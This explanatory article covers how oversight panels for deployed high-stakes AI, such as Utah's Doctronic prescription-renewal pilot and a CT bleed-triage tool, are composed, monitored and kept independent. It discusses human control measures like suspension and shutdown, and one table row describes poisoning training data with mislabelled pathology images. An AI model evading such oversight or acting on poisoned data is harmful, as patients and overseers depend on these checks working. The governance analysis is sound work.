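# Oversight panels for deployed high-stakes AI: who sits on them and what they decide

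## What an oversight panel does

An oversight panel is a standing group that approves, monitors, restricts or reviews an AI system in use, or advises the people who do. Such panels matter most where a system's errors can injure or kill and no person approves each of its actions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "full autonomy" for AI that can make decisions and put them into effect without human approval.

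Since January 2026, the telehealth company Doctronic has run an AI system in Utah that renews existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division will not enforce the rules that would otherwise forbid this for 12 months. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic reports to the policy office monthly, and either the office or the company can end the arrangement at any time, for any reason. For now, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Later phases would drop that step if the results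 are good enough.

The officials who read the monthly report do a panel's work when they decide whether the system may keep operating, for which patients and on what terms. The doctor who checks a renewal is a run-time overseer, meaning a person who watches or approves a system's individual actions while it works.

One of the more consequential things a panel does is choose how a person will oversee the system at run time. The person can be "in the loop", approving each action before it happens, or "on the loop", watching the system act by itself and stepping in when needed. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe how each arrangement fails. In-the-loop approval can become a formality if the designers left no room for the person's own judgment. On-the-loop oversight works only if the person understands what the system is doing and can act before the harm arrives.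 A fuel-injection controller is far too fast for that. With AI-written changes to a large body of code, the bigger problem is that even the developers often don't understand what a change will do. If review comes only after the action, as Utah plans for its later phases, the person is "after the loop" and can at best repair the damage.

Manheim and Homewood distinguish oversight from control, though people often use the words as synonyms. They reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failure, such as a programmed dose limit or a shutdown switch. Oversight is either policy and governance or review after the event, and much of its value lies in detecting failures, correcting them and giving managers a reason to avoid the next one. It can prevent harm only through a control, so a committee's vote to suspend a system prevents nothing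 unless someone can switch the system off. The boundary is partly a choice, since inspectors at the end of an automated production line could count as outside oversight of the machine or as the human part of a larger system. Manheim and Homewood mostly want organisations to state which they mean and how the arrangement is supposed to work.

### Four kinds of body

| Body | Advises or binds | Before or after deployment |
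| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployer's internal committee | Binds, inside its own organisation | Both |
| Regulator's advisory committee | Advises | Either, depending on when officials consult it |
| Government approval board | Binds | Mainly before, with power to withdraw approval later |
| Independent investigator | Usually advises | After |

The deployer is the organisation that puts a system to use, and its committee is closest to the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital's radiology governance committee that limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients. The committee can do this without asking anyone, but it has no authority outside the hospital. If the fault lies in the software, it can only complain to the developer and stop using the product.

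An advisory committee gives a regulator expert advice, which the regulator may ignore. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system went live, and recommended immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the board's role is advisory and that the pilot would continue.

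A government approval board's decisions are binding because the deployer cannot lawfully start without its approval. Reed and colleagues give the example of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets up certification for self-driving vehicles and their operators, including in effect a driving test for the vehicle. Boards that review autonomous weapons inside a defence ministry also belong in this group. Utah's AI office is a borderline case. It is a single office rather than a board, and its agreement with Doctronic expressly disclaims any approval or endorsement of the technology. But Doctronic needed the office's signature to begin the pilot, and the office can modify or cancel it.

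Independent investigators examine what happened after something has gone wrong. The usual model is air-accident investigation, where investigators establish causes and publish recommendations but leave enforcement to the regulator. The case for a separate body is that an approval board investigating the failure of a system it approved is partly investigating itself. Manheim and Homewood argue that review after the event is worthwhile even when nobody can undo the harm, because it pushes managers to reduce risk beforehand, helps the organisation avoid a repeat and warns other firms. They see this as a strong reason for public policy not to allow undisclosed accidents or no-fault settlements where a system relies on this kind of oversight.

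### The tasks in order

Gaube and colleagues use the example of a tool that looks for acute bleeding in CT scans of the head. Suppose a hospital wants to let it sort scans by itself, so that a scan it rates as clear goes into the ordinary queue before any radiologist has looked at it. (The settings and figures below are invented for illustration.)

The panel first sets the approved conditions of use, which are the tasks, people, places and system version that the approval will cover. Here that might mean adults in the emergency department, two models of scanner and one release of the software. Narrow conditions are easier to defend, because evidence about adults is of little use in judging how the system will perform on infants. The conditions can also change after launch. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether Doctronic's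 pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

The panel then decides whether to approve the system. It can use staged authorisation, giving the system more freedom as evidence accumulates. For example, radiologists might read every scan immediately for three months, then read those the system marks "clear" within the hour, then read only a sample of them. The panel should write down beforehand what result would justify each step, because otherwise it will tend to base the decision on the budget.

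The panel also sets the deferral rule, the written conditions under which the system must hand a decision to a human. For the CT tool, these could include a blurred image, recent brain surgery, or an estimated probability of bleeding above 2%. Lowering that threshold catches more bleeds but sends more scans to radiologists who have other patients. The panel makes this trade-off because a developer has no particular standing to decide alone how many missed bleeds are acceptable to save an hour of a radiologist's time.

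Once the system is running, the panel monitors it. Where no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest a crude one: multiply the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If radiologists promptly re-read 10% of the scans that the tool cleared, spot 80% of the missed bleeds among them, and act in time on 90% of those, they rescue 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 7%, of the patients whose bleeds the tool missed. The panel may learn quite accurately from a sample of that size how often the tool fails, but re-reading so few scans protects very few of the patients affected.

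When monitoring results are poor, the panel restricts or suspends the system. Restriction is milder and can be narrow. Utah kept the Doctronic pilot but removed two drugs from its list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Suspension often can't wait for a monthly meeting, so the panel has to authorize a named person to act sooner. In the radiology example, this is the clinical lead, who suspends the tool for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports to the vendor.

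Throughout, the panel needs to record its decisions and the reasons for them, as well as serious incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). It also needs to know how incidents get into the record. Doctronic, for example, must tell the state about any adverse outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but it may never learn that a patient fell ill and went to a different clinic. The panel also investigates the causes of incidents and should revisit the conditions of use in light of what it finds.

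### How the layers of oversight connect

Run-time overseers and panels depend on each other, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* provides a useful framework for understanding how. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, partly in response to legal duties such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

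Gaube and colleagues describe a task layer, made up of the work, the AI system, any people using it and the organisation around them. An oversight layer surrounds it, with its own goals, staff, tools and organisation. They argue that the oversight layer usually needs splitting into at least three parts. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight means reviewing many cases and changing the system or the work around it, for instance by retraining a model whose accuracy has slipped. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

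Every layer runs the same cycle. It monitors the system, assesses the risk against the goals of oversight, decides what to do, intervenes, and watches the effect. Information and requests for help pass between the layers. For example, a radiologist who overrides a wrong output corrects the error for one patient. If she also reports a pattern of errors, a clinical safety officer can compare it with the trend on a dashboard, and the governance committee can then narrow the tool's use. The layers are roles, and one person may hold several, as the radiologist does when she both uses the tool and oversees it.

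Panels fit most naturally in the systemic and compliance layers, so they mostly see what others send them. Gaube and colleagues list preconditions for effective oversight: the right information must be available, overseers must notice and correctly interpret it, they must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable intervention must exist. They have individual overseers in mind, but the list also works well as a checklist for a committee. A panel that relies on the company's own monthly summary might not get the information it needs. Utah's medical board had the medical expertise but lacked the authority to act.

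Gaube and colleagues count a person halting a single output as oversight, while Manheim and Homewood would often call that control, so readers of both papers need to check which meaning applies. The framework is also still a proposal. The researchers tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and it exposed problems such as a risk in the hiring case that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. The trials did not measure whether harm became less likely and less severe, which is how the researchers judge effective oversight.

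### Why a single approval is not enough

Approving a product once makes sense if neither the product nor its surroundings change. Some automation comes close to this, such as a fuel-injection pump. Engineers can specify the situations the pump will meet and build in limits, so a reviewer can learn most of what there is to know by checking the design. One-time approval suits clinical AI and AI agents much less well.

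The most familiar problem is that the software changes after release. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford that once a customer has adopted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the original received. Model drift can also reduce performance without any update, for instance when patients or equipment come to differ from those in the training data. Agents add another difficulty because they choose their own means to a goal and can bring in other AI systems. Reed and colleagues borrow the term "runtime behavioural drift" for changes in an agent's behaviour as its interactions accumulate.

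Results also vary from site to site. Gaube and colleagues cite work by Lasko and colleagues on why clinical models fail to carry over from one site to another. Part of the reason is that the share of alarms that are real depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the CT tool flags 90% of scans that show a bleed and correctly clears 90% of those that don't. In an emergency department where 20% of scans show a bleed, 1,000 scans produce 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, so about 69% of alarms are real. In an outpatient clinic where 2% of scans show a bleed, 1,000 scans produce 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 16% are real. Staff at the clinic would have good reason to start ignoring the tool, even though it is the same version. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that the 90% figures hold at both sites, and different scanners and patients may well lower them.

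Manheim and Homewood conclude that operators must reassess a system's supervision whenever its use changes, even if the system stays the same. They imagine a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes a passenger who could take over in heavy rain. That plan fails when the car carries children. If the car instead pulls over and waits for instructions, somebody has to notice, and on a delivery run there may be nobody inside.

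A reviewer before launch also lacks information that nobody has yet. Reed and colleagues write that developers in the AI supply chain know their model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while users know their purposes but may not know the weaknesses. They add that some risks arise only from the combination and stay hidden until the system is in use. They are equally doubtful about regulators who step in only after launch, and want regulation to be active rather than reactive. Their Microsoft-funded project draws its evidence from online content, data protection, finance and the EU's AI Act, so its argument needs care when applied to hospitals or weapons, though the point about missing knowledge probably applies there too.

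An oversight panel can keep its approval from becoming outdated by tying it to specific conditions of use and defining a material change, meaning a change to the system or its use large enough to require a new review. This threshold is hard to set. Deployers will put off security patches to avoid the paperwork if every bug fix counts, but if only a new product counts, many small updates can turn the approved system into one that no panel has examined.

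## Who should sit on the panel

A panel deciding whether an update to an AI system counts as a material change needs someone who understands what the update does to the model and someone who knows how staff use the system in practice, including on night shifts. One person rarely knows both. A sensible way to choose members is to list the questions the panel must answer and identify who would notice a wrong answer to each.

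The table below does this for ten seats. Most of the errors are surgical examples from *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha et al., 2026), a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons. The errors for the machine learning and ethics seats come from *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink et al., 2026), a systematic review of advice on governing AI in health care. The safety-engineering error is a hypothetical example using the CT tool that sorts head scans by itself.

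| Seat | Question for the panel | Error that could pass if the seat is empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain practice | Does the system suit these patients and this work? | Surgeons use a risk score validated for planned hernia repair on an emergency trauma patient |
| Machine learning | What has the model actually learned? | A model that seems to detect collapsed lungs is detecting the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat them |
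| Statistics | Do the test results support the claim? | A video tool with 98% accuracy on surgical events misses bleeding hidden by smoke |
| Human factors | How will people behave around the system? | A surgeon trusts his first impression over the tool's correct finding and cuts the common bile duct |
| Safety engineering | What happens when a part fails? | The CT tool crashes, and every unsorted scan joins the ordinary queue as if it were clear |
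| Security | Who could tamper with the system? | An attacker adds mislabelled pathology images to the training data, and the model calls malignant tumours benign |
| Law | Is the use lawful, and who is liable for harm? | The hospital signs a contract that makes it pay for the developer's mistakes |
| Ethics | Who bears the errors, and is that fair? | A model treats past spending as a measure of medical need and rates Black patients as healthier than they are |
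| Operations | Who will run the system and check on it? | Accuracy falls for months because auditing it is nobody's job |
| People affected | What would patients notice or object to? | A tool invents a heart condition in a patient's summary, and patients have no way to see or correct it |

Fewer than ten people can fill the ten seats, since a physician with a statistics degree could take two. But relying on one technical person for everything technical is risky. In the chest-tube example, Hussein and colleagues report that 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in a widely used public dataset already had a tube in place. A statistician who tested the model on held-out images from the same dataset would get excellent results. To find the problem, someone has to ask which image features the model relies on, or a radiologist has to look through the images and notice the tubes.

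"Domain practice" also covers more than one profession. Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, argue that hospitals overlook nurses when they fill the clinical seats. Nurses enter much of the data that models use, so they know which fields are reliable on their ward, which a senior physician may not. They are also often the last people who can stop a wrong recommendation from reaching the patient.

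The same list applies to defence with a few changes. Domain practice means having operated the weapon or something close to it. The people affected include civilians who can't attend, so someone needs to be explicitly assigned to argue their case. Choosing members by the office they represent, as the Pentagon does for its working group on autonomous weapons, doesn't guarantee that every kind of expertise is represented.

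### Why five experts can share one mistake

Suppose five panel members vote on whether a system is safe enough to approve. Each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three members are right, which happens with probability

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

So the panel is right 83.7% of the time, noticeably more often than any of its members. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785.

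Now suppose all five trained in the same specialty and share a blind spot. On 20% of cases they are all wrong, and on the other 80% each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each member is still right 70% of the time (0.8 × 0.875), so their individual track records look the same as before. The majority is right on 98.4% of the cases outside the blind spot and none inside it, or 78.7% overall. Adding more members from the same specialty barely helps, because a panel with this blind spot can never exceed 80%. A nine-member panel with independent errors would reach about 90%.

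Replacing one of the five with an outsider who is right 70% of the time on every case, including those in the blind spot, slightly lowers the panel's accuracy, to 77.7%, if the panel simply votes. The other four outvote the outsider in the cases where they are all wrong. If the four recognise those cases and follow the outsider's judgment on them, accuracy rises to 91.7%. That is optimistic, since people are bad at recognising their own blind spots. Still, it suggests that a lone human-factors specialist or patient needs more than a vote. The panel could, for instance, require a written answer to any member's safety objection before it approves a system.

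The model assumes that every question has a correct yes-or-no answer, that members are equally skilled and vote without talking to each other, and that approving a dangerous system is as bad as rejecting a safe one. Real panels discuss cases before voting, which can spread useful knowledge or let a confident chair talk everyone into the same error. They also decide questions of value, such as how many missed bleeds are acceptable, where "right 70% of the time" doesn't mean much.

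### Recommended membership in hospitals

The frameworks that Hussein and colleagues reviewed generally recommend a committee of data scientists or machine-learning experts, AI developers, clinicians, experts in ethics and law, and representatives of patients or other target groups. They recommend involving these people throughout a tool's life, not only at purchase. Hussein and colleagues screened 2,110 articles and included 29 in their results, although their abstract reports 35 frameworks. Organisational structure was one of the less discussed topics, so the recommended membership rests on fewer articles than the total suggests.

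Hashimoto and colleagues recommend a panel of AI and informatics experts, clinicians and patients, drawn from various specialties. They also want a Chief Health AI Officer to vet new models, monitor those in use and retire those that perform poorly. Cary and colleagues name nursing leaders, physicians, data scientists, IT and compliance staff, and patients or their families. They are responding to the US National Academy of Medicine's 2025 code of conduct for AI, which calls for clinicians on oversight teams but doesn't mention nurses specifically. They would also add the views of pharmacists, social workers and case managers, since the same argument applies to other overlooked professions.

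None of these three lists includes a human-factors specialist or a safety engineer. Cary and colleagues do ask for human-factors reviews during pilots, which may be enough for a tool that only advises. The gap seems more serious for a system that acts by itself, because the panel has to know what happens when the software fails and whether anyone will notice.

Hussein and colleagues accept that most hospitals can't seat everyone. Their maturity model, the Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment, has five levels. At level 1, existing leaders make the decisions without a formal structure. Level 2, which Hussein and colleagues call the "ideal minimum" for a health system that already uses AI, requires a basic committee with clinical and IT members. Level 3, the target for community and regional systems, requires a multidisciplinary committee with defined roles and the power to decide.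 Level 4 adds an executive-level AI officer and specialised subcommittees. Level 5 is meant for institutions that set standards for others. A hospital's weakest area determines its level, so a hospital with an excellent committee but no live monitoring stays at level 2.

A level 2 committee fills only two or three of the ten seats listed in the table. That might be tolerable for a tool that drafts letters. A hospital with such a committee shouldn't approve an autonomous system on its own authority, though it could reasonably adopt one that a better-equipped panel has examined.

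### Two national committees

The Digital Health Advisory Committee advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on products such as AI software, wearables and remote monitoring. The original design had a core of nine voting members, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee* page as of May 2024. The FDA's *Charter of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, filed in October 2025, requires only two, including the chair. The agency can add temporary voting members when a meeting needs expertise that the standing members lack.

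The FDA's *Panel Roster* (2025) lists ten voters for the November meeting: the chair, five standing members and four temporary ones. Seven of the ten are physicians and one is a computer scientist. Three of the four temporary members worked in psychiatry, mental health or addiction. Judging by job titles, nobody came from human factors, safety engineering, security or law. The FDA's *Panel Roster* (2024) included the director of a university laboratory on human interaction as a voting member and a data-science director from the device maker Medtronic as industry representative. Neither was on the 2025 roster. The charter lists user experience and cybersecurity among the relevant fields, but the agency doesn't have to appoint someone from each.

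Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to recommend a new set of rules rather than advise on products. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* page lists 12 people, but its *Summary minutes* (2026) for February list 14, including those who sent apologies. The two additional people are a non-executive director of the MHRA and the head of Singapore's health regulator. The chair is an ophthalmologist and professor of regulatory science, and the deputy chair is England's Patient Safety Commissioner, a general practitioner. The others include a machine-learning professor, an epidemiologist, a lawyer and the heads of several health organisations.

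The Commission published its report on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). So the membership of an advisory body can matter a great deal even when, like this one, it has no binding power.

| Body | Experts | Patients and public | Developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
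| Hospital committee recommended in the review by Hussein and colleagues | Clinicians, data scientists, ethicists, lawyers | Members | Members |
| Hospital committee recommended by Hashimoto and colleagues | Clinicians, AI and informatics experts | Members | Not listed; they supply manuals and training |
| Hospital committee recommended by Cary and colleagues | Nurses, physicians, data scientists, IT and compliance staff | Members | Not listed |
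| FDA committee, November 2025 | Ten voters, seven of them physicians | One non-voting consumer representative | None |
| UK National Commission, February 2026 | 14 commissioners, mostly from medicine, research and health organisations | Public consultation and workshops; a patient coalition in a working group | In a working group |

### Experts or lay members

Hussein et al., Hashimoto et al. and Cary et al. all recommend including patients as members, but neither national body gave an ordinary patient a vote. The FDA came closer when it sought a voting consumer representative in its call for nominations (FDA, 2023), but under the 2025 charter consumer representatives can't vote. A patient could still get a vote as a regular member, because patient experience of digital health counts as a relevant field.

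The main argument against lay members is that they can't judge whether a validation study is any good, so they either defer to the experts or object for poor reasons. This argument has some merit, and the FDA has in effect addressed it by choosing a lay representative with technical training. Its consumer representative in both 2024 and 2025 was an assistant professor of biomedical informatics. She can presumably follow the statistics, but it is less clear that she sees what a patient with no technical training would see.

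Lay members belong on the panel because some of its decisions are questions of value, such as how to weigh missed bleeds against shorter waits, and a statistician has no special authority on those. Patients also know things about their own care that staff don't, such as whether they would realise a machine had handled their case.

The UK Commission tried to get this knowledge without lay seats. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, including clinicians and industry as well as the public, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The Health Foundation, a research charity, and the polling company Ipsos also ran workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants put accuracy first and treated human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. They also wanted regulation to match the risk,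 and no group to receive worse care because of AI.

Workshops with 78 people in three places give a much better picture of public opinion than one lay volunteer with one medical history. But a standing panel has to decide what to do about an unexpected pattern of errors a year after approval, when the workshop participants are no longer available to consult. It makes sense to use workshops for general questions, such as which errors matter most, and lay members for ongoing decisions.

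### Developers as members or witnesses

Developers usually know the most about a system, and they have the most to gain from its approval. Hussein and colleagues' list of members includes "AI developers", but the term can cover both a hospital's own engineers, who may build a tool and then help to oversee it, and a vendor's employees, who have a product to sell.

In April 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced limits on employees of regulated companies serving as official members of the agency's advisory committees, where the law allows. He wanted to replace them with patients and family caregivers. The 2025 charter has a similar restriction, except where a statute requires an industry representative.

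The FDA's policy to cut conflicts of interest on its advisory committees may have changed little. Industry representatives had no vote and didn't usually drive the conversation, according to MedTech Dive. One expert quoted in Inside Health Policy's *In Vague Announcement, FDA Says It Will Cut Ad Comm Conflicts* (2025) called the policy "an announcement of nothing" because it resembled the existing one. Another researcher worried that the agency would use the change to appoint less qualified but politically sympathetic members.

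The main argument for keeping industry representatives is that they can explain whether a committee's recommendation is feasible and what constraints the sector faces, for instance in manufacturing. Kanter, a source in BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’*, made this point. The company whose product is under review also attends, but generally can't raise such issues unless a member asks.

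Britain's commission on healthcare AI includes developers in a working group but gives them no seat on the Commission itself. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) lists 31 organisations in the Technology Working Group, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft AI and Palantir. A commissioner chairs the group. This arrangement gives the Commission plenty of technical knowledge, but companies can still influence it through the working group. In February 2026 the commissioners discussed a paper on "earned autonomy", the idea that developers with a strong record might face a lighter review before launch. The working groups, including the technology group, had already discussed the developer's role, and the paper incorporated their feedback. The chair stressed that the idea was theoretical and not under active development.

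For a panel that approves individual systems, it seems better to treat the developer as a witness rather than a member. The developer can submit test data, answer questions and leave before the panel deliberates. The drawback, which Kanter identifies, is that a witness can't interrupt when members misunderstand something. The panel can largely make up for this by sending the developer its draft findings and inviting written factual corrections, which also leaves a record of what the developer tried to change. Excluding the developer's employees doesn't by itself make a panel independent, because members can have other conflicts of interest.

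### General or specialist, local or regional

A hospital-wide committee may have to assess a sepsis alarm, a radiology tool and a prescribing agent in one afternoon. Some frameworks in Hussein and colleagues' review therefore propose specialist subpanels under an executive committee. For example, a subpanel with IT expertise could lead the monitoring of a tool after launch.

Subpanels risk fragmenting oversight. Hospitals have traditionally let individual departments buy their own technology, and Hashimoto and colleagues warn that when AI decisions are made this way, nobody sees the risks across the organisation. For example, two departments might separately approve tools that send alarms to the same nurse. A general committee can see the combined burden if the subpanels report to it. A useful rule in the FDA's charter requires subcommittees to report to the full committee and bars them from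 advising the agency directly.

Temporary experts are a cheaper alternative to permanent subpanels. The FDA's committee had eight nonvoting temporary members in 2024 and four voting ones in 2025. However, temporary experts may no longer be on the panel when monitoring results come in. A panel that relied on an outside psychiatrist when approving a mental-health chatbot should probably invite the same psychiatrist back to review the first incidents.

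Whether panels should be local or regional depends mostly on money and staff. Hashimoto and colleagues expect that many hospitals lack the finances and technical skill to build their own oversight, and suggest partnerships with specialty societies, other health systems and insurers. If twenty hospitals each need a statistician for half a day a week, they can share two full-time statisticians, who can check a vendor's study once for all of them.

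A regional panel won't know that one emergency department has an old scanner or that its night shift is short of radiologists. The University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam (2026), similarly argues that national rules can establish requirements, but how AI fits into a ward also depends on local knowledge and professional judgment. The most plausible arrangement is for a regional panel to examine the model, the statistics and the security once, and for each hospital to decide whether its own patients, staff and equipment meet the conditions for using the system. Each hospital would also have the power to refuse or suspend the system without the region's permission.

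Hussein and colleagues note that a radiology department may reach level 4 while the rest of the health system is at level 2, and they suggest that such departments help the others. This looks like a good use of scarce expertise, though knowing imaging tools well doesn't automatically qualify radiologists to judge a prescribing agent.

### Competence and the shortage of qualified people

Panel members need to understand the questions they decide, and formal authority and the right job title don't guarantee that they will. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) gives examples from European data protection. Some ethics committees reviewing federated learning, which trains a shared model while each hospital keeps its own data, confused access to data with transfer of data. Some data protection officers demanded extra consent from patients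 because they misread the legal basis for research. Both groups were too cautious, which also harms patients when it blocks a project that would have helped them.

She says people who govern AI should know how attackers can extract private information from a model, and be able to interpret different measures of fairness, translate legal duties into technical safeguards, and evaluate a vendor's claims about transparency. Clinicians need other skills, such as reading validation figures and noticing when a tool is being used on patients unlike those in its training data. No panel member needs all of these skills, but each needs enough to recognise when a question should go to someone else.

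Tzortzatou Nanopoulou found no validated test of AI health literacy, so panels don't yet have a standard way to check candidates for it. The most common measure of digital health literacy, an eight-item questionnaire from 2006, asks people how competent they feel, and respondents consistently overestimate themselves. A panel could instead give candidates a vendor's validation report with a known flaw and see who finds it.

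Training is one answer to the shortage. Cary and colleagues describe three stages: learning basic concepts, then interpreting a model's output in clinical decisions, then governing and evaluating AI tools. Nursing has no standard curriculum for this. Cary and colleagues also ask for access to the models' input and output data, and for protected time, since a nurse who must find cover for every committee meeting will soon stop coming. Without these, a hospital can add a nurse to the panel and get very little nursing expertise.

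The workload adds to the problem. Duke University Health System's framework, one of the few that Hussein and colleagues describe as already in use, covered 52 models when its designers published it. Hussein and colleagues also report that most US hospitals use predictive models, but only about half check them for bias and two-thirds for accuracy. When the UK Commission published its report, Jennifer Dixon, a commissioner and head of the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service had the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI safely at the scale needed.

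If a small hospital can fill only a few seats itself, it should probably fill the domain practice, operations and patient seats, because those depend on local knowledge, and get experts in machine learning, statistics and security from a regional partner. Safety engineers and human-factors specialists can also be shared, but they need to visit the hospital.

### Evidence that membership affects safety

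The recommendations above rest mostly on expert judgment. Hussein and colleagues mapped what published frameworks advise, which measures how common a piece of advice is but not whether it works. The UK polling and workshops are evidence of what people want. None of this work links a panel's membership to how many people an AI system harmed.

Cary and colleagues offer the closest evidence on whether nurses should sit on an oversight panel. They cite a widely used sepsis model that performed poorly when outside researchers tested it, as a warning of what can happen when developers ignore conditions on the ward. Hospitals did use a weak model, but the case doesn't show that a nurse on the committee would have stopped it. They also cite nurse-led work on predictive models and a randomised trial of a surveillance system for deteriorating patients, but this evidence is about designing tools with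 nurses rather than about who sits on a panel. They acknowledge that few comparative studies measure what nurses add even to design. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou suggests that poor AI literacy contributed to well-known failures, but she presents this as a hypothesis to test.

Cary and colleagues propose local trials, including stepped-wedge designs, in which sites adopt a change one after another in random order so that researchers can compare sites that have it with sites still waiting. A trial of panel membership would need many hospitals, because serious incidents are rare and one committee's decisions affect only a few systems. An easier first step would be to give differently composed panels the same set of applications, some with known defects, and count how many defects each panel finds. This would test whether panels with the empty seats shown in the table miss the errors one would expect,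 though it wouldn't measure injuries.

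## What makes a panel independent

If management decides who keeps a seat on a hospital's panel, the panel can end up approving whatever management wants, even if all ten members are well qualified. Independence is easier to judge from a set of arrangements that an outsider can check one at a time than from the members' character. The table shows this check for an invented panel at the hospital that wants its CT tool to sort head scans by itself.

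| Part | What to check | How the panel can look independent and fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment and removal | Who picks the members, for how long, and who can dismiss them | Outside professors hold every seat, on one-year terms that the chief executive renews |
| Money | Who pays, and whether the payer can stop | A charity pays the members out of a yearly gift from the vendor |
| Agenda | Who decides what the panel examines | The panel may examine any system that management refers to it, and management never refers the CT tool |
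| Evidence | Who controls the data | Members get the vendor's summary of error rates but can't open the scans behind it |
| Force | What happens if nobody obeys | The panel votes to suspend the tool, and the vote turns out to be a recommendation |
| Publication | Who decides what outsiders can read | The hospital publishes approvals and keeps refusals confidential |

A panel can be ineffective because of one weak part, even if the other five are strong. Utah's medical licensing board, for example, objected to the Doctronic pilot too late and without the power to stop it.

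A panel may also be independent of one interested party but not another. A hospital committee may have no ties to the vendor but close ties to the hospital, which saves money if the tool works. Every member of the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons is an official, so the group can be independent of arms makers but not of the department.

### Designing for fallible overseers

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from evidence that people are often bad at overseeing AI because they lack the skill or have the wrong incentives. His answer draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can reasonably trust a democracy because its institutions assume that officials may be incompetent or corrupt. Elections, courts and divided powers protect citizens if their trust turns out to be misplaced. Laux condenses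 Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six for AI oversight. He wrote mainly about public bodies, but the principles also apply to most panels.

Under the principle of justification, overseers have to show that they are competent. Laux draws on Ben Green's proposal that public bodies justify each algorithm in writing and provide experimental evidence that the planned human oversight works. A hospital could test its panel by adding known missed bleeds to the monitoring data and seeing whether anyone notices. This works well for deaths and injuries, where everyone agrees on what counts as failure, but less well for fairness. Laux warns that a written justification can make a contested value judgment look settled.

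Periodical mandates set fixed terms for members and require auditors to rotate. They stop an overseer from depending on one client's goodwill, but they also remove people just as they become good at the job. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. A nine-member panel could replace three members a year, so that six members always remain who know why the last approval came with conditions.

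One reason to have a group decide is that twelve jurors are harder to corrupt than one. Groups can also pool different knowledge, although they may polarise or amplify a shared error, as the calculation with five like-minded experts showed. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. Laux points out that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by combining judgments, and would add a third if accuracy were the aim.

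"Limited competence of institutions" refers to legal powers rather than skill. Institutions tend to expand and to monopolise decisions, so the principle divides power among several of them. The same reasoning supports separating accident investigators from the body that approved the system. Laux wants several oversight bodies of similar technical ability to check one another, perhaps as competitors in a market. Such a market seems risky if developers choose and pay the bodies, since they might compete on leniency instead of skill.

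Justiciability and accountability let people challenge the overseers through complaints, appeals or claims for damages. A patient whose bleed the CT tool missed could demand a review of the panel's decision to let the tool work alone. The vendor should probably be able to appeal against a suspension too, though the suspension would have to stay in force during the appeal.

A panel should be transparent about its oversight as well as about the AI. It should disclose, in language a layperson can follow, whether a human is really involved, how well its overseers did in tests, and whether they use AI tools themselves. Without that information, patients can hardly use their right to complain.

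Laux expects every applicable principle to improve incentives. He is much less sure about competence. Group decisions may or may not raise it, and rotation may lower it. These predictions come from theory, and he reports no trial of a panel built this way.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta launched its Oversight Board in 2019 to hear appeals against its decisions on Facebook and Instagram posts. In 2022, the Board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), Board members Yoshino and Lemos argue that AI companies should set up similar bodies.

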